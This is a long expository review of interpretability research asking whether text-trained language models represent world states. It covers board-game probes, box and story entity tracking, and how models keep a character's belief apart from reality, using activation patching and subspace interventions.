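# Whose world a text-trained model represents: fiction, false claims, speakers and unstated details

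## What a world state could mean for a text

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. It learns only from text, but good predictions often depend on the situation the text describes. For example, the likely next word after "the glass is" changes once a character has emptied her glass. Researchers have therefore asked whether learning to predict words also leads these networks to build an internal record of the situation, which many researchers call a world model. The content of a world model at any one moment is a world state, which assigns a value to each fact of the situation, such as the colour of each object. A researcher who could locate this record could read what the model represents as true, and perhaps change it.

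The idea is simplest for a text that describes one situation and describes it correctly. Much ordinary writing does neither. People write novels, report other people's mistakes, describe pictures, suppose things for the sake of argument, and leave nearly everything unsaid. Take this passage:

> Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality it is red. In the painting it is green.

Readers can easily tell that the cup is red, that Anna would say it is blue, and that the colour in the painting is green. If asked how big the cup is, a sensible reader will say there is no way to tell.

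These sentences give the cup three colours and no size, so anyone who looks for "the" world state in a model that has processed them must first decide what would count as finding it. A frame is the perspective or context under which a claim holds, such as reality, Anna's belief or the painting. An open detail is a fact about the situation that the text neither states nor implies, such as the size of the cup.

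### Board games, where one true state exists

Some of the clearest evidence for world states inside text-like models comes from board games, though what makes it clear also makes it transfer badly to the cup. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opposing discs they trap. The network, Othello-GPT, was given no board or rules, only lists of moves in a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each tile where a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

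To find out whether the network tracked the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each word at each layer. These probes classified each tile as empty, black or white. The best one misclassified about 1.7% of tiles, while the same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on a network with random weights. The comparison matters because a probe can learn a good deal by itself, even from scrambled information about the input.

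A low error rate shows that a probe can decode the board from the activations, but not that the network uses the board. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in language models, points out that an internal quantity can correlate with a property the model never uses, and that only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded one tile differently, let the computation continue, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions differed from those legal moves by an average of 2.68 moves per case before the edit and 0.12 after it. On a further set of 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

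Later work used a simpler kind of edit, called steering. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) flipped tiles by replacing the activation x with x + αp at every layer, where p is the direction that a probe associates with "this tile is mine" and α sets the strength of the edit. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) edited the model's internal chess board in 5,000 positions, each time deleting a piece that the model was about to move. Of the moves the model then produced, 92% were legal on the board without that piece.

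This works for games because a short program can compute the board from the moves. A probe therefore has a correct label for every tile at every turn, and an edit has one correct result, the legal moves of the new position. Neither is true of the cup, because no program computes its size from the three sentences, and the instruction "make the cup yellow" is incomplete until someone specifies the frame.

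Among board-game studies, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) comes closest to the cup example. The researchers trained one network on an even mixture of standard Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. Many openings are legal in both games but produce different boards, so one list of moves can describe two positions. The network used a largely shared representation of the board, which differed between the games mainly on tiles where the rules were likely to give different results. A small circuit in its middle layers determined which game's rules applied. Steering that circuit on ambiguous openings could push the predictions towards either game. Among moves legal in exactly one of the two, standard Othello's share of the probability rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when the researchers steered towards it and fell to 0.01 when they steered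 towards the variant.

The result was different for another variant, whose rules are so permissive that, of 20 million random games played under them, at most about one still looks like standard Othello after twelve moves. On sequences that do, the network had in effect dropped the variant's board. A probe for that board was about 67% accurate, compared with about 99% for the standard board. A network can evidently represent two states at once, and whether it does seems to depend on whether doing so improves prediction. However, both boards in these experiments are complete. Every tile has a definite state, and no player is mistaken about where the discs are.

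### How much training text is like the cup

Novels are the obvious source of text about situations that never existed. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Books are only one part of such a training set.

Roland and So tested what a model gains from novels by training two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that guesses hidden words in a passage. Each copy learned from two billion words. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other had a quarter of that text replaced with novels. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia-only copy guessed 65% of the words correctly and the other 63%. But the copy trained with novels did consistently better on a couple of dozen words, including words for people ("she", "him", "you"),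 for what might happen ("could", "would") and for what somebody has in mind ("know", "want").

The sentences the two copies generated differed in the same way. The Wikipedia-only model generated sentences about elections, nesting habits and chart positions. About half the other model's output was dialogue, and another quarter narrated what characters thought or did, constantly referring to what they perceived or believed. The numbers are weak evidence, because the sample was only fifty sentences and BERT is tiny by present standards. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because fiction gives a model practice at predicting text that depends on what each character thinks.

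### What readers seem to do

Psychologists, linguists and philosophers studied the same problem for human readers long before language models existed, and three of their ideas recur in the work on models.

The first possible meaning comes from psychology. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) defines a situation model as an integrated mental representation of a described state of affairs. Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch had introduced the term in 1983, when most cognitive psychologists still studied how readers remember the text itself. A memory experiment from 1972 shows the difference between remembering a text and remembering the situation it describes. People heard that some turtles were resting on a log while a fish swam beneath them. Many later thought they had heard "beneath it", meaning the log. People rarely made this mistake when the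 turtles had been beside the log, where changing "them" to "it" also changes the situation described. Psychologists have since applied the idea to film, comics and everyday events, as the review *From Words to Worlds* describes.

Situation models explain how a reader gets from words to a scene, and mental spaces, an idea from linguistics, explain how people keep several scenes apart. Fauconnier, in *Mental Spaces*, describes these spaces as "very partial assemblies" that people construct as they think and talk. Phrases such as "Anna believes" or "in the painting" are space builders, which open a new space for what follows. Links between spaces let a speaker use "the cup" for either the real cup or its painted counterpart. A new space also inherits material from its parent by default, unless something in the new space contradicts it. If the passage had mentioned a cup in the painting without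 giving its colour, Fauconnier's default would make it red. Philosophers of fiction have long disagreed about how far such filling-in may go. Spaces still remain partial, so the idea of a boxing match includes two fighters and a contest but not the fighters' shoe sizes, though a speaker can add them.

Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) describes common ground as the background that speakers in a conversation take for granted together, each presuming that the others do so too. Philosophers often model it as the set of possible worlds that fit what the speakers have accepted so far, and an assertion shrinks the set. Details that are still open vary across these worlds. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) gives the example of two people who have agreed that the day will be dry but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim, so their common ground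 contains worlds of both sorts. The cup's size is open in the same way. Stalnaker also allows the common ground to differ from what anyone believes. It can even be a pretence that everybody recognises as one, which is roughly the position of two people discussing a novel.

Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006), in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, measured how strongly such a pretence can take hold. They used the N400, a negative swing in the brain's electrical signal about 400 milliseconds after a word, which is larger when the word is harder to fit into its context. They played short cartoon-like stories to 42 Dutch students. In one, a peanut dances, smiles and sings about a girl he has just met, and the listener then hears that he was either salted or in love. "Salted", which is true of many peanuts, produced the larger N400. In a companion experiment, a psychotherapist received either a sailor or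 a yacht with emotional problems. Listeners had more trouble with "yacht" than with "sailor" in the opening sentence, but by the third sentence the difference at that word had gone.

The effect might instead come from similarity between words. A story about singing, girls and being crazy about someone contains many words similar in meaning to "in love", and Werning and Cosentino (2017) treat semantic similarity as a serious rival to explanations based on the wider context. However, Van Berkum (2008) had already argued that association between words cannot explain such effects on its own, and that they depend mainly on how a word fits whatever is under discussion, real or imaginary. The experiment also measured only ease of processing. The listeners just had to follow the story, and presumably they all still knew that real peanuts do not fall in love.

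### Two notations and three hypotheses

The simplest world state a model could hold is a function s that gives every variable a value, such as s(colour) = red. The state of a board game has this form. If size is also a variable, s must give it a value too.

The alternative is a function m of two arguments, a frame and a variable, which may also return "open". For the passage about the cup:

- m(reality, colour) = red
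- m(Anna, colour) = blue
- m(painting, colour) = green
- m(any of the three, size) = open

Possible worlds give "open" a precise meaning. For a given frame, m returns "open" if the variable's value differs among the worlds that fit what the text conveys about that frame. If the value is the same in all of them, m returns that value.

A defender of the single state could fairly reply that Anna's belief is a fact about Anna, and the green is a fact about some paint. If we add the variables "colour Anna takes the cup to have" and "colour of the painted cup", one function covers the passage. This is formally right, since anyone can rewrite m as a single function over pairs, although "open" has to be included as a value. We therefore can't learn anything about a network from the choice of notation. There are at least three possibilities, which an experimenter can distinguish by changing one answer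 and observing which others change with it.

(A) The network stores one state. It has a single value for the cup's colour, and every question about the cup draws on it.

(B) The network stores partial models, one per frame, and a question selects the frame.

(C) The network has no standing model. Most language models are transformers, which can use the activations of every earlier word, so "red" remains available as long as the passage does. The network assembles an answer from these activations when a question arrives.

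Now suppose an experimenter leaves the text unchanged but, after the network has processed the last sentence, changes "red" to "yellow" in what appears to be the network's record of the real cup.

| Question | A: one stored state | B: one partial model per frame | C: no standing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the cup really? | yellow | yellow | still red, because the network goes back to the word "red" |
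| What colour does Anna think it is? | yellow | blue | blue |
| What colour is it in the painting? | yellow | green | green |
| How big is it? | a definite size, the same before and after | open before and after | nothing stored; a guess may vary with the wording of the question |

Hypothesis A in this strict form is easy to refute, because a network that answers red, blue and green before any edit cannot be storing just one colour. A looser version is more plausible. In this version, the network stores the real colour, and stores the colours for Anna and the painting as corrections to it. Editing the real colour should then change the other two answers at least a little.

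B and C are harder to separate because a successful edit has the same result under both. If the experimenter changes the activations at the word "red" before the network has processed anything further, both predict yellow for reality, blue for Anna and green for the painting. They differ on where and when an edit works. Under B, the network writes a record somewhere and then relies on it instead of the original word. Under C, changing any apparent record of this kind has no effect, and an edit works only at the source word or at the moment of answering.

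The last row is hard for anyone to interpret. If a model replies "medium", it may have stored the cup's size as medium, or it may have produced a likely word only because somebody asked, and one reply isn't enough to tell which.

Mixtures are also possible, and perhaps more likely than any pure case. The cup is a cup in all three frames, so storing that fact three times would be wasteful. The network in *MetaOthello* shared what its two games had in common and used a separate signal to choose between them. A language model could likewise keep colour values in one shared format and use a separate signal to select the frame.

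### From steering to interchange and DAS

Testing the table on real sentences requires an edit that works, and steering, which is effective on Othello boards, can fail on sentences. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave small open models short texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, followed by a last sentence that names no colour and ends on the word "cup". Probes recovered both colours from the activations at the final word. This fits B and C equally well, since a network that has just attended back to the passage will also have both colours available. To edit the activations, the researchers subtracted the average activation for reality from the average for the alternative frame and added the difference. In the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, this moved the answer to the painting's colour in 48% of cases. Twenty random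 directions of the same length did so in 40% of cases on average, and individual ones ranged from 16% to 58%, so the edit had no effect that a random direction could not produce.

Interchange, which many papers call activation patching, does not require guessing a direction. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, for example the passage about the cup and a donor text that is identical except that the real cup is yellow. At a chosen word and layer, the experimenter replaces the original run's activations with the donor's and lets the computation continue. If the model now answers "yellow", something in those activations carried the colour in a form that the network uses. But a full replacement carries over everything at that spot, so the experimenter cannot tell from the answer alone which part of the activations changed it.

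Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, which Steele and colleagues credit to Atticus Geiger and colleagues, narrows this down. It looks for a small subspace, a handful of directions among the many that an activation has, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies in it. Write h for the original activation, h* for the donor's, and R for a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The edited activation is

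h′ = h + RRᵀ(h* − h)

so that h′ agrees with the donor inside the subspace and with the original everywhere else. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only R, over many pairs of texts, until the swap makes the donor's answer as probable as possible. The experimenter then tries the swap on items that played no part in the training.

On Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along one random direction produced the painting's colour in 58.3% of unseen items, and the hand-built direction scored the same. One learned direction reached 88.3%, two reached 96.7% and four reached 100%. The random swap is the baseline for these scores, because a swap of that size transfers some of the donor's colour whatever the direction.

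A method that searches for whatever changes the answer may find a way of changing it that the model itself doesn't use. Steele and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Denis Sutter and colleagues that if the search may use arbitrarily complicated maps between activations and hypothesis, any network can be made to match any algorithm, so a match is not evidence that the network uses that algorithm. DAS in its usual form avoids the worst of this problem by allowing only flat subspaces. Steele and colleagues added a check by applying a subspace trained on one kind of frame to other kinds. The cup example allows a similar check without further training. An experimenter can train R only to turn the real cup yellow, and then ask about Anna, the painting and the size. The training didn't reward R for changing or preserving any of those answers.

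## Whether a model keeps a running record of a described scene

The simplest text to test has one frame and no mistaken characters, only objects that move around. Hypotheses A and B are equivalent for such a text, because a store with one frame is a single state. The remaining question is whether the network stores a state at all or goes back to the text when a question arrives (hypothesis C).

### Beakers and boxes

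In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave two models, BART and T5, descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain them. Both models have an encoder, which turns the whole text into activations, and a decoder, which generates a continuation. The encoder processes text in both directions, so its activations at a beaker's opening description can reflect much later instructions. A linear probe on those activations recovered the final contents of about 75% of the beakers.

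The researchers also used two texts with the same beginning, one that ended by draining the first beaker and one that ended by draining the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. T5 then continued much as if both beakers were empty. Of the instructions it generated, 75% were possible with both empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited texts.

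Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed these results and found that the contents of most beakers were easy to predict. In 63% of cases the beaker still held what it had at the start. Many others ended up empty, which can be predicted from the word "drain" without knowing what the beaker held before. Together these easy cases made up 87.6% of the items, and the probe was right on 86.8% of them but on only 3.1% of the rest. The interchange has a similar weakness. The copied description always belonged to a beaker that the text had just emptied, so the interchange may have carried over little more than the effect of "drain".

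Kim and Schuster's task describes seven numbered boxes of everyday objects, followed by up to twelve instructions that add, remove or move objects. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". GPT-3 mostly repeated a box's original contents. GPT-3.5 did better, and still listed a box's exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven changes to that box. But as Kim and Schuster note, a transformer can look back at any earlier word, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it stored anything while processing the instructions.

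### Before and after the question

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside three open models as they did the box task: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Most of their results concern CodeLlama-13B. A short version of an item would be:

> The lamp is in Box 0, the comb is in Box 1, the coin is in Box 2. Put the glove into Box 1. Remove the coin from Box 2. Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

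These models process text from left to right, so during the instructions they have no information about which box the question will name. A running record would therefore have to cover every box. A network that assembles its answer at the end needs only the contents of Box 1, which it can start collecting once the final "Box 1" appears.

The researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the last word, "the", with one probe per object in each set. A global probe predicted which box held the object, or "none". A local probe predicted whether the object was in the box that the question was about. A mention probe predicted whether the object appeared in the text. Most of the 100 possible objects were absent from any given text, so the researchers also scored the probes on the mentioned objects alone.

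On those objects, CodeLlama-13B's global probes stayed below 0.3, where guessing gives about 0.12. The local probes reached almost 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5, and the mention probes also did well. The activations at the end encoded which objects the text mentioned and what Box 1 contained, but not much about where everything else was. The pattern in Llama-3.1-70B was similar.

The local score is less impressive than it looks because most of the mentioned objects are not in the box in question, so "no" is usually the right answer. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were correct.

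A network could also keep a running record without storing all seven boxes in one word's activations. It could update a box's contents at each instruction that affects it and retrieve the latest version when the question comes. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box numbers inside the instructions. These probes identified only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted to be there were correct. This test covered only the last layer, so it could have missed a record in earlier layers. However, a separate set of probes, which looked for the accumulated effects of earlier instructions at the same box numbers, also did little better than guessing. I think these results are better evidence against a running record than those from the global probes at "the".

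The network also does not seem to wait for the question and then apply the instructions in order, layer by layer. If it did, probes for a box's early contents should do best in early layers and probes for its final contents in later ones. In the example, Box 1 holds the comb, then the comb and the glove, and finally the comb, the glove and the lamp. Probe accuracy for the earlier and final contents rose around the same layers, and was lower for the earlier contents. This fits a network that gathers the relevant words in parallel, because a box's earlier contents overlap with its final ones.

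Tang and colleagues suspect that the task encourages this. Every instruction names its object, so the network never needs an intermediate state to identify it. Kim and Schuster had also tried instructions that name no object, such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6". A network can't follow those by collecting the objects that appear near "Box 6", so they would be a better test of whether it keeps a running record.

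The models were also unreliable in the setting the probes tested. With no worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B listed a box's contents exactly in at most 23% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 26% to 56%, depending on how many instructions had affected the box. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B reached 91% for boxes that one instruction had affected. A model might keep a better record in settings where it does the task well.

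### One removal, every box

A model that keeps no running record of what is in each box still has to handle changes to the contents. CodeLlama-13B uses a lookup by position, called a lookback, to find objects that an instruction has put into a box, much as it does for objects in the opening description. Removal is harder to handle because the original sentence still places the object in the box.

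Suppose the apple and the cake are in Box 0 and the banana is in Box 1, and the text continues "Remove the apple from Box 0". The correct answer to a question about what Box 0 contains is now "the cake". Tang and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without such a sentence. With the sentence, the removed object ranked lower among the likely next words, relative to the other objects. This also happened when the question was about a different box, though the effect was smaller.

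Probes could decode a "remove tag", a signal that marks the object as removed, at both the object's name and the box number in the instruction. To find out which of these the model uses, the researchers erased the directions that the probe relied on:

h′ = h − PPᵀh

Here h is the original activation, and the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's weights. Erasing the tag at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not, although the probes were more accurate there. The tag that affects the answer therefore marks that the apple is gone, not that it is gone from Box 0.

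This shortcut causes no errors in the original task. Each object exists only once, so an object that leaves its box without entering another has left the scene. Tang and colleagues identified three situations where the shortcut should fail and wrote 300 items for each. The table adapts these situations to the apple.

| Situation | Correct answer | Answer if the tag hides every apple | Object wrongly missing (13B / 70B) | Errors repaired (13B / 70B) |
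|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text says to remove the apple from Box 1, which has no apple. What is in Box 0? | apple, cake | cake | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Box 1 has an apple too, and the text says to remove that one. What is in Box 0? | apple, cake | cake | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
| The text removes the apple from Box 0, then puts it in Box 1. What is in Box 1? | banana, apple | banana | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

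The last column gives the share of errors that disappeared when the researchers erased the tag at the most effective single layer. The impossible instruction is weak evidence by itself, since a human reader might also think the writer meant Box 0. The case with two apples is stronger evidence, because a model that answered from a record of each box would still report the apple in Box 0 after somebody took the other one out of Box 1.

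When the apple came back, Llama-3.1-70B almost never left it out, so the larger model must use the order of the instructions to some extent. Erasing the tag repaired few of these errors in CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model still had to determine which instruction came last. Llama-3.1-70B's repair rate was 50%, but this is based on only a handful of errors.

### Stories and conversations

Models do much better on text that is closer to ordinary prose. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses short stories built from templates, in which someone tidies a room, moving things such as keys and postcards between drawers, bags and baskets. The question is where one of the objects ended up.

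The researchers first tested 48 native English speakers, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After the researchers excluded people who scored below 50%, the rest answered 75% of open questions correctly, and 79% when choosing between two answers. Accuracy on open questions fell from 87% for stories with one object in one place to 65% for stories with three objects and several moves. The object's position in the story made no significant difference, so people's main difficulty seems to have been the number of things to track.

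The researchers tested the models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to two continuations, one where the character picks up the object from the right place and one where the place is wrong. Accuracy in Pythia, a family of open models, rose from 54% at 70 million parameters to the human level at 410 million and 90% at 12 billion. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect however complicated the story. Replacing the objects with made-up words, or with absurd choices such as a cathedral, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were evidently not just guessing from where an object such as a key usually goes.

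But a model can do all this without a running record. In the example stories, the answer is always named in the passage where the character last puts the object somewhere, so a model only needs to find that passage. In the box task, by contrast, it must list everything in a given place, which may mean combining several sentences. The comparison with people is also uneven, because they read the story before seeing the question, while a model can attend to the whole story as it answers. Looking up the relevant passage would explain why the large models' accuracy stayed flat as the stories grew more complicated, but so would a sufficiently good record. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that tests of a model's output cannot identify its algorithm.

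If a model keeps a record, the record should at least change when the text does. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues tested this in *PRAGWORLD* by making small changes to two-person conversations. In one, a speaker who originally says he left watermelons in the garage says instead that he left oranges there. Other changes negate a verb, alter a number or replace "and" with "or". The benchmark has 500 conversations altered by hand and 2,114 produced with a partly automatic method, each with a yes-or-no question.

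The main score, robust accuracy, counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers the original and all its altered versions correctly. On the handmade set, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the originals correctly, but its robust accuracy was 49%, which none of the other nine models beat. Vashistha and colleagues conclude that the models' internal world models are brittle.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. A score that requires several correct answers will be lower than a score that requires one, even if the alterations make the questions no harder. When the altered conversations were scored one at a time, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 72%, only slightly below its score on the originals. The model was also right on 95% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 55% of those whose answer was "yes", so some of its errors probably come from a preference for "no".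 The researchers also ran interchanges between original and altered conversations, but they replaced the activations of all the matching words at once, so the results cannot separate the effect of a record of the scene from that of the altered words themselves.

### A record spread over several words

The failed global probes alone are evidence only against a record that a linear classifier can read at one word. The network could use a more complicated format or spread the record over many words. The missing apples are better evidence against hypothesis A, and equally against B, because any record the model answers from should keep the boxes separate, whatever its format. But they show only that these models did not rely on a complete and accurate record for this task.

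Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, give a reason to look beyond single words. They asked six open models to count identical items in a list. A linear probe could read the running count at the final word of the prompt, but changing that reading almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at all the items' positions, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the six models.

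Dai and Fan then tested Gemma-4-26B on short histories in which objects swap places twice. They replaced the activations at the second swap with those from a donor history that had a different first swap, and left the first swap untouched. If the model always worked out the locations from the original words, this should have had little effect. Its answers moved towards the donor's locations in 28% to 59% of questions across conditions, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. Its answers about the first swap were still correct in all 48 histories. The activations at the second swap therefore seem to have carried some of the result of the first, as a running record would. However, the difference from the sham edit is modest, and the experiment covers only one model.

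Copying activations at fewer words may not be enough. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) copied activations at the last one or four positions of a prompt with 64 observations into a prompt with 8. Qwen3-8B's answers did not move towards its answers to the 64-observation prompt. With four positions copied, Qwen3.8-27B's answers moved by 10% to 14% of the difference between its answers to the two prompts. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but this result also suggests that the last few words hold at most a small part of what the model uses.

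A model may not depend on its record even when the record affects its answer. When Dai and Fan let Gemma-4-26B reason in writing before answering, the model reread the history and undid the effect of the edit in 38 of 39 cases.

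## Separating what a character believes from what is true

Nobody in the box task is wrong about where anything is. When a text includes a mistaken character, a cup can be one colour while the character believes it is another, so hypotheses A (one stored state) and B (one partial model per frame) make different predictions. The lookback, the lookup by position that CodeLlama-13B uses to find objects in boxes, is also part of how models handle beliefs.

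### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters believe. Their dataset, CausalToM, contains very short stories with two characters and two objects. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question might be what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" if the character neither performed nor saw the relevant action.

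The researchers propose that the model gets to "coffee" in four steps:

1. As it processes the story, the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first. Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup next to the ID of coffee. The IDs of Carla and the cup act as an address, and a lookup at that address returns the ID of coffee.
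3. When the question arrives, the model copies the IDs of the character and container it mentions to the last word of the prompt. This copy is a pointer. Attention, the operation through which a transformer draws information from earlier words, matches the pointer to the address at "coffee" and returns "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. "Second drink" now acts as a pointer of its own. It leads back to the same word, and this time the model retrieves "coffee" itself. This is the answer lookback.

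An interchange supports step 4. The donor story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the donor's prompt into the original run. Copying them after layer 56 of the model's 80 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 stories they tested. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. But "beer" is the expected result if the activations at those layers carry only "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story.

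To test step 2, the researchers used a donor with the same two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the activations at "beer" with those at "beer" in the donor, where it is the second drink, and did the same for "coffee". Only the words' IDs changed, yet the answer switched to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38. The researchers also swapped the IDs at the characters and containers, but this changed the answer reliably only when they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, as they should if both are copies of the same IDs.

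This mechanism is partly B and partly C (no standing model). While processing the story, the model records who filled what, but it records this as positions and still looks back at the original word to identify the drink.

In some of the stories, Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he too should believe the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model then uses a third lookup, the visibility lookback. It marks the sentence about who can see whom with a visibility ID, and later words use a copy of that ID to retrieve information about the character being watched. To test this, the researchers copied activations from a donor story in which a character who originally saw nothing can see the other's actions. Copying those for the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink at layers 10 to 23, and copying those for the question and answer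 did so after layer 31. Between these ranges, only copying both worked, as expected while a lookup is in progress, since it needs a matching address and pointer. The researchers suspect that the lookup returns the ordering ID of the character being watched, but they could not confirm this using stories with only two characters.

CausalToM's main weakness for this question is that its characters never hold false beliefs. Bob and Carla fill different containers, so each character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. A model could answer every question from a single true state plus a list of who knows what. Prakash and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of the same lookbacks in BigToM, a benchmark that includes false beliefs, at similar layers but in different subspaces. None of the three models they tried could consistently answer the visibility questions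 in stories with three characters.

### A slot for the value and a router for the frame

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies texts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. The text breaks off after "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is", and the model supplies a colour. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

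A model could get such items right by repeating the last colour in the text, so the researchers randomised the sentence order and compared accuracy between the two orders. The smaller Pythia-2.8B failed this check on a related task, where its accuracy halved when the relevant event came first. A model could also succeed by copying the only colour in the text, so every conflict text contains two. On a harder task, about what one character thinks another believes, a 3B model scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two.

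The base models, which had no training to follow instructions, tended to repeat the last colour mentioned until the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples were worded differently from the test items so that the models couldn't learn to copy from one kind of sentence. When asked what Anna believed, the models then gave her colour 82% to 100% of the time and the real colour at most 3% of the time.

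To find where the model keeps the two colours apart, the researchers used DAS to identify a subspace that controls the answer about Anna's belief when they replace its contents with a donor's. They then tested that subspace on the question about reality, and tested a subspace trained on reality on the question about belief. A transfer score of 100% means a subspace controls the other answer as fully as its own, and 0% means it does no better than a random subspace. Transfer was 95% for Qwen2.5-14B, 89% for Mistral-7B and 87% for OLMo-2-7B. With materials in place of colours, it was 94% for Qwen2.5-14B. Steele and colleagues call this subspace the value slot because it carries a value such as "blue" whichever frame the value belongs to.

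This result shows that the model encodes the colour in the same format, along the same directions, in both cases. It does not show that changing Anna's colour also changes the real one, which hypothesis A predicts, because the researchers asked each question in a separate run. It is also unclear where the swap took place. Steele and colleagues locate the slot at the value token (the colour word), but their description of the method puts the swap at the moment of answering. If the swap happened then, the model may already have selected a colour, and swapping a subspace that carries the selected colour would change either answer. The result would therefore be weaker evidence about how the model stores the passage.

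The slot does not separate belief from reality, but Steele and colleagues found a small subspace of the activations at the last word of the question that does. They took a donor text that states a belief about a different object in a different colour, say a green hat, and copied this subspace from it into a question about the cup that the model would normally answer with "red". The model instead answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is, in 100% of cases. Since it never answered "green", the subspace evidently carried something like "give the believed value" and no colour. Copying from a donor text about reality had the opposite effect on questions about Anna. The paper calls these subspaces routers because they select the frame, belief or reality, whose value the model gives.

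The table shows what each edit does to the cup if the donor's colour is green.

| Subspace copied from the donor | Text breaks off after | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot | "Anna thinks the cup is" | blue | green |
| Value slot | "In fact the cup is" | red | green |
| Belief router | "The cup is" | red | blue |
| Reality router | "Anna thinks the cup is" | blue | red |

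The belief router and the reality router are separate directions. Using one in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before they tested Mistral and OLMo-2.

To check that the model normally uses the routers, the researchers erased them from runs with no donor. In OLMo-2, this reduced accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to 0% and on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%, as the model moved towards the other frame's colour. Erasing the wrong router or a random subspace made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also fell to nearly zero, though it started from only 60% on belief and 77% on reality.

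One check on the routers failed in the Qwen models. Adding the belief router to a question that is already about Anna should change nothing, but it disrupted some of the answers. The researchers attribute this to donor activations that differ slightly from those the model would normally have at that point. The check was uninformative in Mistral because the belief router preserved 67% of the answers and a random subspace preserved 63%.

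When the question doesn't specify a frame, as in "The cup is", the models give the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. This would fit the looser version of hypothesis A, in which the model stores the real colour and treats Anna's as a correction to it. But the model could equally store both colours in the same way and default to the real one only when it reads the question.

These results limit what an experimenter can conclude from editing a model's record of a situation. Suppose she asks only about reality, finds the value slot, and uses it to change "red" to "yellow". The same directions would have worked just as well on the colour Anna believes the cup to be, so the edit doesn't show that she has found where the model keeps the cup's true state. She has changed the value in "the cup is red" without learning whose claim it is.

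In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy, from layer 1 to layer 28, whether the word belonged to the belief or to reality. This is compatible with a slot that doesn't record this distinction, because the slot occupies only a few of the thousands of dimensions in the activations at a word. The words "Anna believes" or "In reality" come before the colour, so attention can bring information about them to the colour word in the first layer. A probe can then detect that information whether or not the model uses it.

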